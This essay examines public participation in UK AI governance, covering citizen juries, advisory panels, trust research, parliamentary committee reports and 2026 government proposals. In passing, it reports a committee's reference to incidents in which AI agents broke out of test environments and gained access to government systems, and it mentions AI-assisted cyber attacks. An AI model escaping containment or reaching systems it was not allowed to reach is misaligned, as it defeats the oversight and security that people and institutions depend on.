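In *AI Funders Conference*, Tim Davies says that the panel shaped the design of surveys, the award of grants and the presentation of findings. He led the panel for Connected by Data, so he is assessing a project he helped run. One clear result is that Oman's team took the members' advice and published the evidence review as a webtoon, a comic that readers scroll through. The panel probably influenced the grants late in the process, since the fund had closed to bids before the first meeting.

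Anna Beckett, who convened the panel, reports in *Getting the best from a public advisory panel* (2025) that its members felt they could have contributed more if they had been involved early enough to help design the project's strands of work. Beckett adds that organisers can easily ask the wrong questions. Members are no more expert in public engagement than in AI, so they give poor answers when asked how to engage the public. They are better at saying where to find people and what would put them off. The panel's role counts as involvement on the IAP2 spectrum, and the researchers kept control of the project.

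The panel's members came away with different views of AI. In their article for Connected by Data, they wrote that some of them had become more optimistic and others more concerned. They also defended people's right not to take part.

A community project in Tower Hamlets, in east London, reached people with less experience of such discussions. *Knowing AI, Knowing U and AIKONIC*, by the arts group The People Speak, describes how the group and the artists Manu Luksch and Mukul Patel worked with vulnerable teenagers and with older clients of the mental health charity Mind. The Public Voices in AI fund paid for the project. Each group of participants attended six workshops between September 2024 and January 2025.

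Participants first listed every contact they had with technology in an ordinary day. They turned these contacts into fictional scenes, made drawings, clay figures and sounds for the scenes, and performed them as filmed shadow plays. Luksch found that even the shyest participants would perform from behind a screen. This is a practical way to address a problem in Kennedy's BBC study, where some people living in poverty stopped talking when the discussion turned to data.

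The participants wanted more control over their dealings with AI, a right to reach the human behind the machine, and clear notice of when they were dealing with an AI and who ran it. The right to reach a human resembles the jury's human fail-safes, and since these groups had not heard Kennedy's talk, the similarity modestly supports the idea that people want this without prompting. But Luksch and Patel have made art about surveillance for years, and they will have influenced the discussion, as Kennedy influenced hers. The organisers showed the films to invited audiences and hoped to develop them for campaigning, so influencing policy was still an aim.

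### Small, costly and easy to ignore

Twelve jurors cannot represent a country, and Kennedy and her colleagues do not treat theirs as representative even of the jurors' own demographic groups. But a small group can raise a concern that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, and a survey can then measure how common it is. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, larger exercises tend to stay abstract and may dilute the concerns of the people most affected with the opinions of those who have less at stake.

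Another option is to run many small exercises. According to the University of Sheffield, Oman and her partners launched a case book in July 2026 covering more than 80 participatory and deliberative processes on AI, with over 200,000 participants in total. The case book shows that such work is feasible in many countries, but the combined number of participants does not make any one process representative.

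Good deliberation is expensive. The jurors' vouchers came to only £840, but expert witnesses cost much more, so two of the researchers took that role. This saved money but made the problem of framing worse. Defenders can point to the harm done by getting a system wrong. Aaronson and Moreno mention Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim supposed overpayments from people on benefits. Nobody can show that a jury would have stopped it, but people on irregular incomes could have told officials how their earnings varied. For a minor change to a website, a few interviews with users would be enough.

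Openness about framing helps readers judge a jury's conclusions, but it comes after the jurors have reached them. Jurors would gain more from hearing witnesses who disagree, or from choosing some of the witnesses themselves. Participants can also reject the frame. Davies recalls that during the People's Panel on AI in 2023, an audience member asked experts on stage why they were starting with technology instead of what is good for society. The panel had spent its time in London preparing questions like this.

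The lack of decision power is the hardest objection to answer, because even a well-run jury can be used to justify a decision that officials have already made. Organisers can reduce this risk if, before recruiting anyone, they name the decision that is still open and the person who will reply to the recommendations. Oman and her partners make a similar proposal for the United Nations, where "docking points" would connect community assemblies to official negotiations.

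Davies describes one case in which discussion did influence the rules. In October 2025, Connected by Data and England's Department for Education gave schools a lesson plan for debating AI in education, and classes sent in their views through an online platform. According to Davies, the results directly influenced national safety expectations for AI products in schools, strengthening the prohibitions on tools that manipulate pupils' emotions to keep them engaged, pose as humans or drift into giving emotional advice. The department kept the final decision, so the pupils had little power on the IAP2 scale, yet they seem to have had more effect than many citizen juries.

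## How the argument compares with UK AI policy

Kennedy's argument depends on governments asking people about AI to find out what they should do, including which systems they should drop. People in and around UK government have more often presented asking as a way to build trust in a technology the government has already decided to spread through the economy, because people who distrust AI are slow to use it. Both reasons can lead to the same survey or citizen jury, and the difference shows only when the public objects. A government that wanted guidance can use the objection to decide what to do, while one that wanted faster adoption will see it as a problem to overcome.

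### Kennedy's work on trust

In a 2014 poll by the Royal Statistical Society, only 6 per cent of people had high trust in the way internet companies handled personal data. People also trusted institutions less with their data than in general. Researchers called this a "data trust deficit", and Kennedy's University of Sheffield profile lists a briefing of hers with that title. The usual remedies were to teach people more about data, improve privacy practices one organisation at a time, or let individuals keep their data in a personal store.

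Steedman, Kennedy and Jones (2020), in *Complex ecologies of trust in data practices and data-driven systems*, questioned whether more trust was the right aim. Drawing on their focus groups about the BBC, they argued that people often have good reason to distrust data-driven systems. They wrote that distrust "can be appropriate" in cases such as Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and racism in the algorithms of the American criminal justice system. They also quoted the philosopher Annette Baier's view that "trust-busting can be a morally proper goal".

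Steedman and colleagues based their argument on the difference between trust, which is an attitude, and trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or system being trusted. Trust is reasonable only when that person or system deserves it, so they wanted organisations to make their systems more trustworthy instead of trying to improve people's understanding of them. They cited research on attitudes to science, in which the idea that people who understand more will trust more "remains unproven".

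Steedman and colleagues also linked distrust to inequality. Wealthy and well-educated people tend to trust others more, and people with insecure lives have more to lose when somebody betrays their trust. Someone without savings may lose their home if a payment is a month late. People's experience of one institution also affects how much they trust others, so a single organisation may not be able to win trust by improving its own practices. Steedman and colleagues call these connected influences "complex ecologies of trust" and suggest that society may need collective solutions too. The idea explains why local remedies disappoint, but it does little to help a BBC manager decide what to do.

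Others have reached similar views. An essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Should more public trust in data-driven systems be the goal?*, starts from how structural inequalities shape trust. Even techUK (2021), the technology industry's trade association, published an article arguing that trustworthiness should be the goal. The article also warned against mistaking use for trust, since people may use a system only because they feel unable to opt out.

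### The case for raising trust

Distrust of AI can also do harm, as Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) argue in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation. Their survey of 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025 found that 39 per cent saw AI as more of a risk to the economy, while 20 per cent saw it as more of an opportunity. The most common barrier to using AI, cited by 38 per cent, was a lack of trust in its content. Gilbert and Zandermann fear that low trust will delay services that work well. They compare AI with genetically modified crops, which sell little in many countries because the public views them negatively, despite their potential to reduce hunger. Kennedy and her colleagues have written much less about this kind of harm, such as when a patient refuses a reliable scan because it involves AI.

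Gilbert and Zandermann want people to have "justified trust" in AI rather than blind trust. Such trust depends on good intentions behind a system and on the system working reliably, and they say marketing cannot produce it. They recommend testing AI in real public services, giving regulators more capacity and letting the public take part in choosing and designing uses. They also propose a National AI Discovery and Participation Centre, although the exhibitions and virtual experiences they describe would mostly explain AI to visitors.

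Kennedy could accept most of these proposals, but she would probably think Gilbert and Zandermann treat too much as settled. They advise the government neither to ignore public opinion nor to pause its AI plans until attitudes change. They say that the owners of a system that causes harm or brings no benefit should improve it. Kennedy has said that societies should also be ready to abolish such uses.

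The survey is less useful for deciding how to raise trust. Among weekly users, 26 per cent saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of non-users. Gilbert and Zandermann describe a spiral in which use and trust strengthen each other. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether use or trust came first, and people who distrusted AI from the start may have stayed away from it.

Gilbert and Zandermann distinguish AI that people choose to use, such as a chatbot, from AI that other people use on them, in welfare, hiring or policing. Distrust is a serious barrier to the first kind because people can refuse to use it, but a much weaker barrier to the second, since a benefits department can score claims whether or not the claimants trust the software. A government that listens to the public only to speed up adoption therefore has least reason to listen about the second kind, where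 Kennedy thinks it most needs to. Gilbert and Zandermann reply that people may withdraw from services they distrust, citing a Dutch court's warning to that effect about SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud. That is a real risk for the state, but claimants who need the money for rent would find it very hard to withdraw.

### From Bletchley Park to the spending review

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI partly because it thought the summit's focus was too narrow, according to Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*. The panel's members, who followed the summit from outside, spent four intensive days learning about AI.

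At a conference in March 2024, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, answered a question about public voice. Computer Weekly's account of the session is kinder than Connected by Data's. It reported that McLean said adopting AI successfully would require public participation and earning the public's trust, and that "it's up to us in the civil service to be trustworthy". She knew of no existing consultation process that would give citizens a meaningful say, and saw a chance to "review and reset" how the government deals with people.

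The two accounts are compatible if McLean supported participation in principle but had no method in mind. McLean made officials responsible for earning trust, much as Kennedy would, but the purpose was still adoption. James Scott, an adviser to the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, was blunter at the same conference, saying that engagement was often superficial and came after officials had made the key decisions.

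The advisory panel for Public Voices in AI had an earlier chance to advise government in November 2024, when officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked its members about early design ideas for the Digital Centre of Government, a new central team for digital public services. The timing was good because the officials were still working on the design. Connected by Data lists the session in its account of the panel but does not say what the officials did with the advice.

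In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was meant to make the UK a global leader in AI. Gilbert and Zandermann think the government will struggle to carry it out without broad public support. Here they treat the public as people whose support the plan needs after ministers have chosen its aims. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, Responsible AI UK wanted the plan to state how historical data affects human rights and how growth in AI would comply with the Equality Act.

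Panel members went to Parliament in March 2025, when the project was presenting its results. Five of the six then wrote an article, published by Connected by Data, ahead of that year's government spending review, which they expected to promote AI in public services. They said that less than a quarter of the population felt represented in decisions about AI, slightly lower than the share in the project's own survey. The article asked business leaders, project managers and young engineers to talk to the people their work affects. The panel members wrote that good engagement goes beyond market research because designers and the public think through a design's consequences together. They were especially worried that schools were adopting technology without enough thought for young learners.

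### The proposals of 2026

In February 2026 the University of Sheffield put together a panel at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The organisers played recordings of school students from Luton talking about AI in education, and showed videos and photographs of other citizens giving their views. In *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI*, Davies guessed that direct testimony from people affected by AI made up less than 1 per cent of what delegates could encounter at the summit. The panel took place in the British pavilion and lasted about half an hour, so it let the students be heard but didn't involve them in any negotiation.

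Davies concluded that research on public views was plentiful but too easy to miss. He proposed a shared case book, a large exhibition stand and a place at summits where citizens could meet delegates. He and his partners carried out the first two in Geneva that July, alongside the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

They also published the white paper calling for a citizens' track, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, which Davies wrote with Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson. Its summary gives both reasons for listening to the public. The paper warns that without participation, AI deployment and governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash, which even a minister whose priority is speed could accept. But it also calls for communities to audit AI systems and to have "hard civic power" to hold decision-makers to account, which is much stronger than Kennedy's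 "inform".

At the end of July, Davies wrote in Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) that the proposal's next steps had no dedicated budget, although he hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the next UN dialogue. By September the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for these assemblies. The home page of the Citizens' Track on AI listed universities, charities and campaign groups as supporters, but no national government.

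In the UK, the government's efforts still centred on trust and growth. In June it launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a more ambitious recommendation to the UK government for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, whose members would be randomly selected to match the make-up of the population.

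On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found that the risks were particularly acute for already minoritised groups, giving the example of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses and place more responsibility on developers, who can now pass liability to the organisations that buy their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer people's emotions.

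The committee shares Kennedy's concern about unequal harm, but it approached the problem through rights. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses. It lists academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology firms and regulators among the kinds of witness it heard from. It does not list members of the public as a separate category, although some of the campaigners may have experienced harm directly. None of the headings in its chapter of proposals concerns public participation. A prisoner whom software wrongly labels as dangerous might gain more from an enforceable right than from a seat on a panel. But someone still has to decide which uses of AI are dangerous enough to ban, and prisoners would have no particular part in that decision.

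The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), arguing that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it. It said recent incidents had damaged that trust, including some in which AI agents broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. It proposed controlling developers through compulsory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. Seeking public trust for the sake of growth can therefore lead to the safer systems that Steedman and colleagues asked for.

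The committee was less open to a public role in setting the limits. The first gap it found in the UK's safety framework was the lack of a definition of acceptable harms and risks. It said the Government should ultimately make these decisions, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. It did not include the public among these advisers. Scientists can estimate how likely an accident is, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept, or on who should bear it.

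On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that humans must keep control of AI. He also set out four principles to discuss during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good.

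Two of the principles concern the public. Developers and governments should tell people about the risks, and people should be able to feel confident that AI does good. Neither involves asking people what they want, and both sit at the lowest level of the IAP2 spectrum, "inform". Burnham called the session the start of a "new conversation". In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister said the intervention had come from talks with AI companies, the government's AI Security Institute and other leaders.

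Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This democratic position is aimed mainly at companies that might otherwise decide for everyone. It would be compatible with a citizens' assembly that advised ministers, which would benefit from the openness about incidents that Burnham wants. The G20 presidency would be an obvious opportunity for the government to try one.

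### Access and influence

Kennedy's colleagues and partners had plenty of access to British institutions in these years. They had the meetings with officials and the event in Parliament, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records that Sarah Kiden of Responsible AI UK and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave evidence to its inquiry. The committee later shared some of their concerns, but many of its other witnesses shared them too.

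There is no documented case of a UK government decision on AI that changed because of Kennedy's research or Public Voices in AI. The nearest example is the schools discussion of October 2025, which took place after the project had ended. Davies credits the discussion with influencing the rules, but he was describing his own organisation's work.

Officials at the November 2024 session could have changed a design because of something a panel member said without recording why. Public Voices in AI also lasted only a year, a short time in which to change policy. Officials could show whether the panel influenced them by publishing what it recommended, what they changed and what they rejected. Without that record, the evidence is only that people in government heard public voices, not that those voices informed a decision.

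Davies's explanation that the evidence is easy to miss is probably incomplete. A minister who sees the evidence at an exhibition stand still has no duty to respond to it. The "docking points" proposed for the UN would at least give negotiators a set occasion to respond.

### Is frontier AI too fast or too technical?

Some decisions are too urgent to put to a jury. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In the letter Burnham read out, the AI Security Institute said, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. If a model is attacking a hospital's computers, experts have to act within hours and should not wait for a jury to finish its discussion.

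But much AI policy moves more slowly than that. The human rights committee began its inquiry in July 2025 and published its findings 14 months later, and it admitted that no report could keep pace with the technology. The People's Panel took four days, plus time for recruitment and preparation. If slowness ruled out public deliberation, it would rule out parliamentary inquiries too.

The technical objection is strongest for questions such as whether a safety test is reliable, and weaker for questions about acceptable risk or whether the state should use AI in a given area at all. The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combined a representative poll with a deliberative exercise across the UK on how to regulate medical AI. AI companies have also experimented with public participation. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues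 (2024) point to Meta's Community Forums and to Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped to write principles for a model. They see these as first steps and think democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. Davies and his co-authors go further and say the evidence is clear that participation can bring people into highly technical global discussions, though it is harder to show that those people improved the outcome.

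Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, responds to the objection that AI is moving too fast for democracy by arguing that the public should decide its pace. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. This independence would protect the assembly from pressure but leave it without anyone to enforce a slower pace. Governments would have to agree to act on its decisions, and companies in several countries would have to comply.

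A standing assembly within one country, like the one recommended in Edinburgh, is a more practical answer to the problem of speed. Its members could agree in advance on the risks they would accept and the uses they would refuse, and ministers could then apply those limits in an emergency. They would already know the subject, so they could also meet at short notice when the technology changed. But they would need to be replaced periodically, because people who advise on AI for years gradually stop being ordinary members of the public.
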